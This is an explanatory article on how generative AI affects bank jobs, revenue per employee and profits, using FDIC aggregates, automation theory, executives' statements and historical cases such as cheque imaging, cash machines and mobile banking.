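# Does AI Make Banks More Profitable or Only Shift the Work? Evidence on Jobs, Revenue per Employee and Who Gains

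## How a bank's labour, costs and profit fit together

Banks do much of their work by handling information. Their staff check documents, assess borrowers, answer customers, trade securities, write software and keep records, and for decades banks have bought machines to do parts of these jobs. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, came into wide business use in late 2022 and can do office tasks that earlier software could not. Since then banks have cut staff in some functions, hired in others, and reported high profits while spending heavily on AI.

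The staff changes may or may not explain the profits. A bank that needs fewer hours of work may keep the saving, pay it to a software supplier or contractor, or lose it when customers leave for better rates at a rival. Telling these outcomes apart requires knowing how a bank's accounts work and what economists mean when they say that a machine replaces labour.

### What banks earn and spend

A bank pays interest to depositors and other lenders, earns a higher rate by lending their money out or buying bonds with it, and keeps the difference, called net interest income. The net interest margin is this income as a percentage of the assets that earn it. The bank's revenue is its net interest income plus fees for cards, accounts, advice and managing investments, and any gains or losses from trading.

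The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks, adds up the accounts of all the banks it covers. In 2025 these banks had revenue of $1,076 billion and a net profit of $296 billion, according to the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile*. The figure for pay comes from the FDIC's *Income and Expense* (2026), a set of quarterly series, and the figure for premises comes from a companion FDIC series.

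| Insured US banks, 2025 | $ billion | Per 100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Net interest income | 738 | 69 |
| Fees, trading and other income | 338 | 31 |
| **Revenue** | **1,076** | **100** |
| Pay and benefits | 294 | 27 |
| Premises and equipment | 52 | 5 |
| All other operating costs | 259 | 24 |
| Provisions for loan losses | 93 | 9 |
| Tax | 79 | 7 |
| **Net profit** | **296** | **27** |

(Small losses on securities account for most of the remainder.)

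Pay is about half of a bank's operating costs. Technology spending has no separate line in the accounts. Programmers' salaries count as pay and the computers a bank owns count as equipment, while bills from data-processing and consulting firms go into "all other" costs, along with advertising and legal fees. An outsider therefore cannot tell from these accounts how much a bank spends on AI. Operating costs exclude provisions, which are the sums a bank sets aside for loans it expects borrowers not to repay.

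Banks subtract the interest they pay depositors before they arrive at revenue, so it does not count as an operating cost. In 2025 they took in $1,243 billion of interest and paid out $504 billion. If a bank shares a saving with its depositors by paying them a better rate, its revenue falls and its operating costs do not change.

A higher profit in a year of staff cuts is weak evidence that the cuts produced it, because lending, interest rates and trading also affect profit. A tenth of the industry's 2025 pay bill is about $29 billion. Ordinary changes in lending and interest rates added more than that to bank revenue the same year, when net interest income grew by $39.6 billion. American Banker's *Bank earnings rise in Q1, though margins tightened* reported that in the first quarter of 2026, trading revenue and gains on loan sales lifted banks' noninterest income by 5.8% from the previous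 quarter, while net interest income fell. Profits kept rising, to $90.1 billion in the second quarter (FDIC, 2026).

### Five measures

**Headcount** is the number of people a firm employs, often measured in full-time equivalents, so two half-time clerks count as one. The FDIC counted 2.05 million employees at insured US banks at the end of 2025, 0.2% fewer than a year earlier. Those banks spent 5.8% more on pay in the last quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024, so payroll can rise while headcount falls. Headcount usually excludes contractors and the employees of outsourcing firms, so a bank can lower it by moving work to them.

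**Revenue per employee** is a bank's revenue divided by its headcount. For insured US banks in 2025, it was roughly $526,000. The measure excludes costs, which is the main reason it is an unreliable guide to profit.

The **efficiency ratio**, or cost-to-income ratio, is operating costs as a share of revenue, and lower is better. The FDIC excludes from those costs the gradual write-down of intangible assets, such as purchased customer relationships. A bank can improve its ratio without cutting costs if its revenue grows faster than they do. Between the first and second quarters of 2025, the industry's ratio fell from 56.2% to 55.6% for this reason, even though operating costs rose by $364 million, according to the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile* (2025). The ratio also leaves out loan losses, so a bank that lends to riskier borrowers at higher rates will look more efficient even if many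 of them default.

**Operating leverage** is the amount by which revenue grows faster than operating costs. In 2025, US banks' revenue rose 6.5% and their operating costs rose 3.5%, so their operating leverage was 3 percentage points.

**Return on equity** (ROE) is yearly profit divided by shareholders' capital. It was 11.8% for US banks in 2025. Of the five measures, ROE comes closest to what shareholders care about, and it accounts for loan losses and tax. But managers can raise it without raising profit by buying back shares, which reduces the bank's capital.

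Results from a single bank show how fast these ratios can move. At JPMorgan Chase (2026), the largest US bank, second-quarter revenue rose 28%, from $44.9 billion in 2025 to $57.3 billion in 2026, while operating costs rose 15%. That gave the bank nearly 13 points of operating leverage. Its efficiency ratio fell from 53% to 48%, even though it spent $3.5 billion more than in the same quarter a year earlier. ROE reached 24%, compared with 17% for the whole of 2025. Part of this was a one-off. The bank's return on tangible equity, which leaves goodwill and similar items out of the capital, was 29%, but 23% without what the bank classes as significant items. Crediting AI with the whole improvement would therefore mean crediting it with those items too.

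### What a machine does to the demand for labour

The standard way to think about automation starts from tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models a firm that produces by completing a range of tasks and assigns each one to either people or capital, which includes software. Automation moves tasks from people to capital. This has two opposing effects on the demand for labour.

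Automation affects a bank's need for labour in two ways. The first is displacement, where machines take over tasks that workers did, so the bank needs less labour for a given level of output. The second is the productivity effect, where machines do those tasks more cheaply than workers, so costs fall, output grows, and the bank needs more people for the tasks it has not automated. For example, if software reads the payslips in mortgage applications, the bank needs fewer people for that task. If mortgages then become cheaper to process and the bank makes more of them, it may need more people to judge the difficult cases.

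Technology also creates tasks that did not exist before and that people do better than machines, such as database design or computer security in an earlier generation. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. Put together:

*change in demand for labour = productivity effect − displacement + new tasks*

A firm's wage bill is, by definition, its value added (revenue minus what it buys from other firms) times the labour share, the part of value added that goes to workers. In the model, automation always lowers the labour share, but its effect on the wage bill depends on how much value added grows. If automation cuts the labour share from 50% to 45%, value added has to grow by about 11% to keep the wage bill the same.

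Mediocre technologies, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", do the most harm to labour demand. They are just good enough to replace a worker but save so little that hardly any extra output follows. Acemoglu and Restrepo gave automated customer service as an example in 2019, before generative AI, and the systems of late 2026 are far more capable. A better machine brings a larger productivity effect but can also take over more tasks, so we cannot tell from the model alone whether the net effect on labour demand has become better or worse. Replacing expensive labour also saves more than replacing cheap labour, so by this reasoning a bank gets a larger productivity effect from automating part of an analyst's job than from automating the same number of hours in a low-wage call centre.

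Some AI in banks improves work that machines already do, as when a bank replaces an old fraud-screening program with a better one. This is not automation in this sense, because no task passes from a person to a machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat such improvements as a deepening of earlier automation, which affects labour mostly through the productivity effect and should tend to raise demand for workers.

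Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the size of these effects in the US private sector. From 1947 to 1987, displacement lowered the demand for labour by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%, so the two nearly cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement lowered demand by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Productivity growth also slowed. Where an industry's labour share fell by more than the prices of labour and capital could explain, they inferred that displacement caused the rest of the fall. This method assumes competitive markets, which is a risky assumption for a bank, because its labour share also falls when its interest margin widens and pay does not keep up.

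Work lost in one industry can move to another. The labour share in American farming fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870 as farms mechanised, yet the total demand for labour grew because activity moved to manufacturing, which used more labour for each dollar of value added. The same could happen if work moved from banks to the firms that serve them, but a count of bank employees would not show it.

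### Where a saved hour can go

A bank employee who used to spend ten hours a week on summaries and reports might spend six with an AI tool. At first, income doesn't change, and the bank still pays the same salary, plus the fee for the tool. The four hours saved may go into longer breaks, more careful work or a calmer week. The employee may value these, but they don't add to the bank's profit.

Saved hours lower a bank's payroll only if the bank cuts jobs or leaves vacancies unfilled. This is harder when each employee saves only a little time. If ten people each save a tenth of their time, the bank can do without one of them only if it can rearrange the work so that nine can do it. Dismissals also bring severance costs in the first year.

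The bank can keep the employee and use the saved hours for more client calls or loan applications, or it can move the employee to a different job in the firm, which is called redeployment. This raises profit only if there is demand for the extra work. For example, a lender with few applicants gains nothing from being able to process twice as many.

Part of the saving goes to suppliers. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) divides the cost of adopting AI into three parts: a fixed cost, such as licences and the first installation; a cost that grows with the size of the bank, such as moving data and connecting systems; and a cost for organisational complexity. Using data on 809 US financial institutions from 2018 to 2025, Kikuchi estimates that adoption lowered return on equity (ROE) by 4.28 percentage points. The list of costs is useful, but the estimate deserves little weight because Kikuchi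 counts a bank as an adopter when its regulatory filings mention generative AI, which is a poor guide to how much it uses or spends. The estimate also seems too large, since it is more than a third of a typical bank's ROE and the industry's ROE was the same in 2025 as in 2022.

A supplier may also sell the labour itself. If a bank dismisses staff and pays an outside firm to do their work, or to check the AI's output, the labour has only moved to another employer. Finally, the saving can reach customers. Rival banks can buy similar tools, and if one uses its lower costs to offer better rates or faster service, the others may have to match it. Economists call the share of a saving that reaches customers pass-through.

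### One bank, four outcomes

A hypothetical bank has revenue of 100 and operating costs of 60, including 30 in pay. Its profit before loan losses and tax is 40. These proportions are close to those of US banks in 2025. The bank then adopts an AI system that costs 1 a year and frees 10% of staff time, worth 3 in pay. If the bank neither uses the freed time nor cuts its pay bill, profit falls to 39.

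In case (a) the bank cuts a tenth of its staff. In (b) it keeps everyone, and they use the time saved to bring in 4 of extra revenue. In (c) all banks make the same cut as in (a), and competition lowers this bank's revenue by 2. In (d) the bank makes the same cut but pays a contractor 2.5 to do the work. The ROE figures assume shareholders' capital of 250.

| | Before | (a) Staff cut | (b) Staff earn more | (c) Cut, then competition | (d) Cut, then contractor |
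|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 104 | 98 | 100 |
| Pay | 30 | 27 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| AI and contractor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Other costs | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Profit** | **40** | **42** | **43** | **40** | **39.5** |
| Revenue per employee | – | +11% | +4% | +9% | +11% |
| Efficiency ratio | 60% | 58% | 58.7% | 59.2% | 60.5% |
| Operating leverage (points) | – | +3.3 | +2.3 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
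| ROE before tax | 16% | 16.8% | 17.2% | 16% | 15.8% |

Revenue per employee rises in every case, even though profit is flat in (c) and falls in (d). It rises least in (b), the most profitable case, and as much in (d) as in (a). The efficiency ratio and operating leverage are better guides to profit because they include what the bank pays the contractor. But both rank (a) above (b), although (b) earns more, and both improve in (c), where profit is unchanged.

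The cases also differ in who ends up with the money. The AI supplier gets 1 in every case. In (a) and (c), staff lose 3 in pay, and the remaining 2 goes to the bank in (a) and to customers in (c). In (d), staff again lose 3, but the contractor receives 2.5, so the bank loses 0.5. Case (b) is the only one in which the bank gains without cutting its pay bill. The extra 4 comes from customers, who may be new or may have left a rival. If all of the bank's other costs are purchases from outside firms, its labour share falls from 43% to between 39% and 41% in all four cases, even in (b), where nobody loses a job.

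These results depend on the numbers assumed. Case (b) is more profitable than (a) only if the staff who stay bring in more than 3, and it lowers profit if they bring in less than 1. The contractor in (d) would leave the bank better off at any price below 2. If the AI supplier raised its price from 1 to 3, the gain in (a) would disappear, but revenue per employee would still be 11% higher.

Even the good outcomes would be hard to detect from outside the bank. Case (a) adds 0.8 percentage points to ROE before tax, which is about as much as the yearly ROE of US banks varied between 2021 and 2025 (from 11.4% to 12.2%). Over the same period, their net interest margin rose from 2.54% to 3.30%.

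## Four answers to who gains from automation in banks

Banks' published accounts rarely show who gained from automation, so bankers, analysts and consultants disagree about it. Some expect shareholders to gain because lower costs will raise profits. Others expect banks to get more work done with about the same number of staff. A third group expects competition to make banks pass the savings on to customers. Sceptics think AI has changed little so far or costs more than it saves.

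The same person can hold more than one of these views. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, expects AI to remove jobs in parts of the bank, plans to move people to other roles, and thinks customers will eventually get the benefit.

### Shareholders gain

If software can do much of a bank's work for less than its staff cost, and rivals don't force the bank to share the saving, the bank keeps it as profit.

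Mike Mayo, who analyses large US banks for Wells Fargo Securities, made this case in 2024. According to Fortune's *Banks bet on a tech surge*, he thought a "sea change" in employee efficiency had begun after decades of slow improvement. He forecast that technology would cut bank branches by 25% and back offices by 40%, and that it would double incremental margins, the share of each extra dollar of revenue that a bank keeps as profit.

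The evidence for a fundamental change was weaker than it looked. Deposits per employee rose 21% in 2020, to $7.5 million, and reached $8 million in 2021, but households and firms were depositing government support payments and unspent cash during the pandemic. Fortune also calculated that banks' revenue rose 31% between 2009 and 2022 with roughly the same number of employees. US consumer prices rose about 36% over those years, so unless Fortune had already adjusted for inflation, revenue per employee fell in real terms.

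Interest rates and markets can also produce the high margins that Mayo forecast. Andrew Crowell of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Fortune that the best of the boom in bank shares might be over, because falling interest rates would reduce what banks earn on lending. In the first half of 2026, JPMorgan's revenue from trading, investment banking and related business beat the bank's expectations by $6.5 billion and added only $1.5 billion in costs, according to Webull's *JPMorgan Chase Reports Q2 2026 Results* (2026), a transcript of the bank's July call with analysts. Unusually busy markets brought in that extra revenue, and the bank kept 77 cents of each dollar of it before tax.

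In January 2025, Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial-data company Bloomberg, forecast that banks worldwide would cut up to 200,000 jobs within three to five years. The 93 chief information and technology officers it surveyed expected a net 3% cut in their workforce on average, and nearly a quarter expected a cut of 5% to 10%. It also thought that AI could make banks' pretax profits 12% to 17% higher in 2027 than they would otherwise be, adding up to $180 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street job losses may top 200,000 as AI replaces roles* (2025).

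Job cuts could supply only a small part of that profit. Pay and benefits at US banks averaged about $143,000 per employee in 2025. At that rate, cutting 200,000 jobs would save about $29 billion a year, or about a sixth of the $180 billion. The rest would have to come from other savings or from extra revenue. Eight in ten respondents expected generative AI to raise productivity and revenue by at least 5%. The forecast profits therefore depend largely on what the remaining staff do. The respondents were judging the much weaker tools of 2024, so their estimate of job cuts may prove too low.

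On 19 May 2026 Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that earns most of its money in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, announced that it would cut more than 15% of its corporate-function roles, such as back-office jobs, by 2030. Li calculated for Reuters that this meant more than 7,000 people. Bill Winters, the bank's chief executive, said this was not cost-cutting, and that the bank was in some cases replacing "lower-value human capital" with the capital it was investing. Mothership's *StanChart CEO says sorry for ‘lower-value human capital’ phrase* (2026) reported that Winters apologised for the choice of words on 22 May, after widespread criticism.

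The targets Standard Chartered published with the announcement depend more on growth than the remark suggests. The bank wants its cost-to-income ratio to fall from 63% in 2025 to about 57% in 2028, while income grows by 5% to 7% a year. If it meets both targets, its costs will still rise by 5% to 11% over the three years, so Winters was literally right that the plan is not cost-cutting. The bank also wants income per employee to rise by about 20%, which it could achieve with roughly the same number of staff if income grows as planned. Shareholders would gain because income would grow faster than costs, and the bank expects its return on tangible equity to reach about 18% in 2030.

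These forecasters have an interest in the outcome. Mayo's clients are investors, and the technology chiefs in the Bloomberg Intelligence survey were judging the value of systems they buy and run. Winters was speaking to shareholders, who seemed to like the plan. *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that the bank's Hong Kong shares rose 2.5% that day.

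### Banks do more with about the same staff

Banks can grow without cutting staff if they use the hours that AI frees for extra work. TABInsights, the research arm of the trade publisher The Asian Banker, argues that this is already happening. It studied 25 of the world's largest banks and found that their combined headcount was almost the same in 2025 as in 2011, while revenue per employee rose at most of them.

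TABInsights explains this by how jobs combine tasks. The jobs it calls "weak-bundle" roles consist of separate, repeatable tasks that software can take over one by one, such as checking identity documents or reconciling accounts. "Strong-bundle" roles are much harder to automate because they combine technical knowledge with client relationships, judgement and responsibility to regulators. A bank may therefore need both fewer document checkers and more wealth advisers. JPMorgan, for example, went from about 7,000 wealth advisers in 2020 to 10,000 in 2025.

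DBS, Singapore's largest bank, is the main example. Its chief executive, Tan Su Shan, expects AI to reshape office work but says its immediate role is to help people and AI systems work together. DBS is retraining engineers, call-centre workers and others to work alongside AI agents, and plans to open 18 wealth centres across Asia by the end of 2027. Between 2021 and 2025, revenue per employee rose by about $122,000 at both DBS and JPMorgan, even though both banks added staff.

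Most of the period that TABInsights studied came before generative AI, so stable headcount up to 2025 may be weak evidence of how newer systems will affect jobs. DBS announced in 2025 that it would cut its workforce by 10% over three years because of AI, according to 凤凰网. TABInsights also calculated that if the world's largest banks copied the cuts that Standard Chartered has planned and HSBC was reportedly considering, the industry could lose 400,000 to 520,000 jobs by 2030, at least twice the Bloomberg Intelligence forecast.

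Winters has also made the case for stable headcount. In November 2026 he told a conference in Hong Kong that Standard Chartered had about 100,000 staff, the same as 11 years earlier, although it had automated about 25,000 roles and replaced them with others. That is roughly 2,300 roles a year, faster than the pace of the cuts announced in May. The bank's headcount will therefore depend on how many roles it creates as well as how many it automates.

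JPMorgan also plans to move staff to new roles. In February 2026, Dimon said that AI had displaced people at the bank, that the bank offered them other jobs, and that it had "huge redeployment" plans, according to Fortune (2026). On the July call, he said JPMorgan had cut jobs by 30% or 40% in "discrete areas" and had offered most of the people affected other work at the bank. He did not say how large these areas were, how many people accepted, or whether their new jobs paid as well. The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs* attributed all of these cuts to AI, which Dimon did not do.

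Bank executives have good reason to favour this account in public. They need staff to use AI tools, and staff are more likely to cooperate if they expect better jobs rather than dismissal.

### Customers gain

On the July call, an analyst asked Dimon when AI might slow the growth of JPMorgan's costs. Dimon replied that no bank benefits uniquely from AI, because they will all use it to serve customers better, and that customers will ultimately benefit. Dimon argued that if banks could keep the gains from technology, their margins would be 80% after 20 years of computerisation. US banks' net profit was 27% of revenue in 2025.

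Dimon also explained how smaller rivals would catch up. Fiserv and FIS, which supply software to many smaller banks, will sell them AI tools as well, so a small bank would not need JPMorgan's technology budget of nearly $20 billion to offer similar services.

The argument shows that banks did not keep all the gains from computers, but not that customers got them. Some of the money could have gone to employees, software suppliers or the cost of meeting new regulations. The 80% figure is an illustration, and Dimon gave no calculation for it. The argument also does not establish how long a bank can keep its gains before rivals catch up. Dimon accepted that a bank might get ahead for a while, and a few years of higher profits could be worth a lot to shareholders.

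Dimon also applied the argument to ROE, saying that a bank that earned 50% on its equity and grew by 10% a year would be as large as the US economy in 50 or 60 years. Such growth could not last. But a bank can have a high ROE without growing quickly if it pays out most of its profit as dividends, so the example does not rule out lasting gains for shareholders.

The consulting firm McKinsey made a similar argument in its 2025 review of global banking. It projected that AI could cut some categories of cost by up to 70% before offsetting expenses, and lower banks' total costs by a net 15% to 20%, but that competition would then erode the gain. For US banks in 2025, a net cut of that size would have been worth $91 billion to $121 billion, or about a quarter to a third of their pretax profit. If McKinsey is right about the savings, shareholders and customers would have roughly that much to divide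 between them.

Dallerup, Dietz and colleagues (2026) argue in McKinsey's *Global Banking Annual Review 2026* that customers also captured the gains from earlier technology. When music went digital, listeners paid for CDs, then for smartphones and streaming subscriptions, whereas banks paid for call centres, websites and mobile apps on their customers' behalf and kept most branches open. Customers gained convenience, but banks' productivity lagged.

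Customers can also gain from AI they use themselves. Dallerup and colleagues describe AI agents that move a customer's idle cash to whichever account pays the most interest and bring it back in time for bills. Banks earn much of their income from deposits on which they pay little, so widespread use of such agents would cut their revenue even if the banks had automated nothing.

Some newer banks seem to be counterexamples. Nubank in Latin America has 131 million customers, about 10,000 employees and an ROE of about 30%. Revolut in Europe has 69 million customers, about 12,000 employees and an ROE of about 35%. Their shareholders are keeping a large part of the gain from running a bank with few staff. However, these banks could also force older rivals to offer better terms, so customers across the industry may still benefit.

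Dimon benefits from saying that customers will gain. The claim lowers investors' hopes for cost cuts, helps defend a large technology budget, and sounds better in public than a promise of higher profits from fewer jobs. McKinsey sells advice to banks, so it also benefits from warning them that they could lose their gains.

### AI has changed little, or costs more than it saves

Banks were cutting jobs long before generative AI, as they closed branches, merged and replaced old systems. Some critics therefore suspect that banks now blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI washing". After Winters's remark, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which regulates banks there, asked Standard Chartered whether it was using AI as a pretext for layoffs, according to 凤凰网.

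Barclays has presented AI as a minor cause of its job cuts. In October 2026 it announced about 5,000 cuts, or 5% of its workforce, as part of a programme that it expects will save more than £1.1 billion in 2027 before costs. *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026) reported that the bank's finance director, Anna Cross, credited AI with reducing the need for software developers, but also pointed to a 10% fall in call-centre volumes and to changes in how the bank staffs its branches.

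Executives' explanations for job cuts are weak evidence either way. Investors may reward a bank for cuts it attributes to AI, while staff and politicians may be angrier about them. Winters's choice of words changed with the audience. A memo to staff after the investor event said lost roles reflected "changes in the work, not the value of our people", according to Morningstar's *Standard Chartered CEO Winters says AI comments taken "out of context"*.

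Other sceptics accept that AI is changing how banks work but expect it to lower profits at first, because a bank pays for new systems and training before it has reorganised its work around them. Accounting makes the dip look deeper. Dimon said on the July call that some of JPMorgan's spending would show very good returns if the bank could treat it as investment instead of recording the cost straight away. Kikuchi's unreliable estimate that adopting AI lowers ROE is an extreme version of this view.

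The cost of running AI models could also grow. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, called it trivial for 2026 but expected it to rise faster in the second half of the year, according to The Next Web. Some of the spending may never raise profits, because its purpose is to keep customers from leaving. When analysts asked Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, whether the bank's investments were mainly defensive or meant to win new business, she answered "Both". PYMNTS's *The Real Bank Earnings Story Was the AI Spending Boom*, which covered five large US banks' results in July 2026, found that executives generally avoided presenting AI as a quick way to cut costs.

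The sceptics have some support from history. Dallerup and colleagues report that banks spend more on technology than the next four industries combined, yet US productivity figures for 2010 to 2022 put banking among the weakest industries. But those figures end before generative AI came into wide use. In July 2026, Bank of America was using only a little over 100 of its roughly 300 approved applications of AI, so even if AI has had little effect on its profits so far, that effect could still grow.

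### Where the views disagree

The table shows what each view implies. Its predictions for pay are mostly inferences, because the people who hold these views have said much more about jobs and costs than about pay.

| | Headcount | Efficiency ratio | Prices and service | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders gain | Falls, or grows much more slowly than revenue | Falls and stays lower | Little change | Takes a smaller share of revenue |
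| Banks do more with the same staff | Stable overall; falls in support work and rises in advice and technology | Falls if extra revenue exceeds extra costs | More service at similar prices | Rises for advisers and specialists; weaker for junior and support staff |
| Customers gain | Could fall or stay stable | Falls at first, then rises most of the way back as revenue shrinks | Better rates, lower fees or better service | No clear prediction |
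| Little change, or a net cost | Follows ordinary restructuring | Unchanged, or higher while banks invest | Little change | Little change |

A falling efficiency ratio is therefore compatible with several of these views, and so is stable headcount. To choose between them, we need evidence on more specific questions:

1. Did cheque imaging, cash machines and mobile banking reduce the number of bank jobs, or did banks find other work for people?
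2. Since 2021, which banks and which kinds of job have lost staff, and have new roles made up for the losses?
3. How many of the recent job cuts did AI cause, and how many would banks have made anyway?
4. When AI saves employees time, do they produce more, does the bank spend less, or does neither happen?
5. How much of the rise in revenue per employee comes from technology, and how much from interest rates, inflation, markets and outsourcing?
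6. Do firms that adopt AI go on to earn higher profits than similar firms that don't, and how long does it take?
7. How much of a cost saving does competition pass on to customers, and how quickly?
8. When firms automate, what happens to the pay and careers of the workers who stay and of those who leave?

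## What cheque imaging, cash machines and mobile banking did to bank jobs

People who expect AI to change bank jobs without removing many of them often point to the cash machine, which spread across the United States while the number of bank tellers stayed roughly the same. Two other large rounds of automation followed. In the 1990s banks began to work from photographs of cheques instead of the paper originals, and after 2010 customers began to bank on their mobile phones. All three changes happened long enough ago for us to count the jobs afterwards.

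### Cheque imaging

The most detailed evidence on cheque imaging comes from a single bank. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied two departments of one of the 20 largest US banks, which they call Cabot Bank. They interviewed managers and staff 25 times, watched the work for about 20 hours and used the bank's records of pay and productivity. In 1994 Cabot began to photograph each cheque as it passed through the sorting machine and installed software that read the amounts. Staff in both departments could then call up any cheque on a screen, whereas the paper cheque could be on only one desk at a time.

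The deposit department, downstairs, handled ordinary cheques. Before imaging, a single "proof machine operator" took out the staples, typed in each amount, added up the deposit and traced any error. By 1999 the software could read 57% of the cheques, and managers had split the remaining work into three jobs. Preparers removed staples and turned the cheques to face the same way, keyers typed the amounts that the software could not read, and balancers traced errors. The operators had earned about $10 an hour in 1998 dollars. Preparers earned $9.51 and balancers $11, while the best keyers made $13.50 with bonuses. Most of the operators retrained as balancers.

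Cabot's cheque-processing department needed 67 workers for each million cheques it processed a night in 1988 and 53 in 1998. It still grew from 67 people to 148, and Cabot laid nobody off, because the nightly volume rose from 1 million cheques to 2.8 million. But most of that growth came from smaller banks that Cabot had bought, and other workers had presumably processed those banks' cheques before. If those banks also needed 67 workers per million, 2.8 million cheques would have required about 188 people at the 1988 rate. Total employment in this work would then have fallen by about 40, even though Cabot's department gained 81 workers.

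The exceptions department, upstairs, dealt with the roughly 3% of cheques that needed individual attention. These included cheques that would overdraw an account, cheques that customers had asked the bank to stop, and cheques large enough to need a signature check. Each clerk handled one type of problem. If a customer who was short of cash wrote several cheques and then asked the bank to stop them, three clerks would search for the same paper cheque. The bank might then wrongly charge both an overdraft fee and a stop-payment fee. When managers asked the clerks how to improve the work, they suggested dividing it by customer account, so that one person would deal with every problem on an account.

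Cabot began this reorganisation before the imaging system was ready. To the managers' surprise, the reorganisation alone cut the staff needed to handle 65,000 exceptions a day from 650 to 530. Imaging then cut the number to 470. The remaining jobs were broader and better paid. Clerks received 80 hours of training, and average pay rose from $10.64 an hour to $13.50 after inflation, although the earlier figure leaves out the fifth of the department in more senior grades. Based on those averages, the hourly wage bill fell by about 8% while headcount fell by 28%, so the clerks who stayed received a large part of the saving.

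The same cameras narrowed jobs on one floor and broadened them on the other because the remaining tasks differed. Removing staples from cheques teaches a worker nothing useful for balancing deposits. Autor and colleagues suspect that one person had done both only because passing paper between desks was costly, and images removed that reason. But a clerk who knows about a stop order can see that an overdraft on the same account may be a mistake, so it makes sense for one person to handle both.

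Managers also had some choice in how they designed jobs. The deposit department followed a template from the equipment vendor. The vice-president in charge of exceptions wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs", and achieved this. Some other banks installed imaging but kept their exceptions clerks in narrow jobs.

Job design thus affected people's work and pay, but it didn't protect the number of jobs. The redesign upstairs removed 120 positions, twice as many as the imaging system. Cabot avoided layoffs because about 30% of the department's staff left every year anyway, so the cuts mostly hurt people it would otherwise have hired. People with only a high school education had held almost all the lost positions, and managers said the new hiring process favoured college graduates.

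It is also unclear how many of these cuts the technology caused. Cabot could have reorganised its paper system years earlier, but *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), the researchers' shorter account of the case for the Boston Fed, reports that managers said they had been busy absorbing newly acquired banks. The prospect of imaging may have led them to act. Imaging eliminated 60 of the department's jobs if we count only its direct effect, and up to 180 if it also prompted the reorganisation.

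Computers in the 1990s could do only tasks that programmers could write down as rules, so people still read the bad handwriting and handled the awkward accounts. The AI systems of late 2026 don't need such rules and can do much of that work. Cabot is therefore a better guide to how managers rearrange jobs than to how much work will be left for people.

### Cash machines

Chemical Bank installed an early US cash machine on Long Island in 1969. Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) put the number of machines at 60,000 in 1985 and 352,000 in 2002. Over the same years the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 to 527,000.

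The economist James Bessen offered the best-known explanation. Cash machines made a branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches to compete for customers. According to Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, a branch in the average urban market needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Starting from 100 branches, the sum is:

*1988: 100 branches × 20 tellers = 2,000 tellers*

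*2004: 143 branches × 13 tellers = 1,859 tellers*

Without new branches, 700 of the 2,000 jobs would have disappeared. The new branches restored about four-fifths of those 700, so the total fell by 7%. Bessen adds that the tellers' remaining work became more valuable. They spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, to whom the bank could sell loans and other profitable services.

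The figures of 20 and 13 per branch are too high to be tellers alone. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* counted 552,860 tellers. At 13 per branch, they would have filled about 42,500 branches, but the country had roughly twice as many. Bessen's figures probably include everyone who worked in a branch. Hannan and Hanweck (2008) measured total staff per branch over the same years, though it is unclear whether Bessen used their data. If the figures do cover all staff, Bessen's calculation explains why total branch employment held up, and the evidence that teller jobs survived comes from the government's counts.

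Growth in the number of tellers slowed sharply after 1985. The US had just under 300,000 tellers in 1970, according to Lewis (2026), in *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*. Their number grew by about two-thirds in the 15 years to 1985, when cash machines were still fairly rare. It grew by only 5% in the next 17 years, while the number of machines rose almost sixfold and the US population grew by about a fifth. The machines may have prevented a lot of hiring without reducing the number of tellers. A wave of failures among savings and loan associations also reduced employment in the industry.

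Banks opened more branches not only because branches had become cheaper, but also because many states relaxed their restrictions on where banks could open them in the 1980s and 1990s, as the economist Timothy Taylor pointed out on the blog Conversable Economist when discussing Bessen's work. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *The Decline of Bank Branching*, consider deregulation the main force behind changes in branch networks before the financial crisis of 2008. Rising local demand for banking also contributed, according to *Did Local Factors Contribute to the Decline in Bank Branches?* (2019). The 43% growth in branches therefore does not measure the demand that cash machines created. If states had kept their old rules, banks with the same machines might well have cut tellers in the 1990s.

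Hannan and Hanweck found that much of the rise in bank branches came from banks replacing thrifts, the savings institutions that specialised in home loans. If Bessen's 43% growth figure counts only the branches of banks, part of that growth may be existing branches that changed owner. Hannan and Hanweck also found, in *Recent trends in the number and size of bank branches*, that branches shrank more in markets where their number grew more. This fits Bessen's explanation, but the same pattern would appear if banks had spread their existing staff over more branches.

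### Mobile banking

The number of tellers was still rising in 2007. By 2025 it had fallen by 44%.

| Year | Tellers in the US |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 |
| 2004 | 552,860 |
| 2007 | 607,960 |
| 2011 | 544,150 |
| 2020 | 423,570 |
| 2023 | 340,820 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 |

The figures up to 2023 come from the 2002, 2004, May 2007, May 2011, May 2020 and May 2023 editions of the bureau's survey of employers. The last two figures come from the bureau's employment projections.

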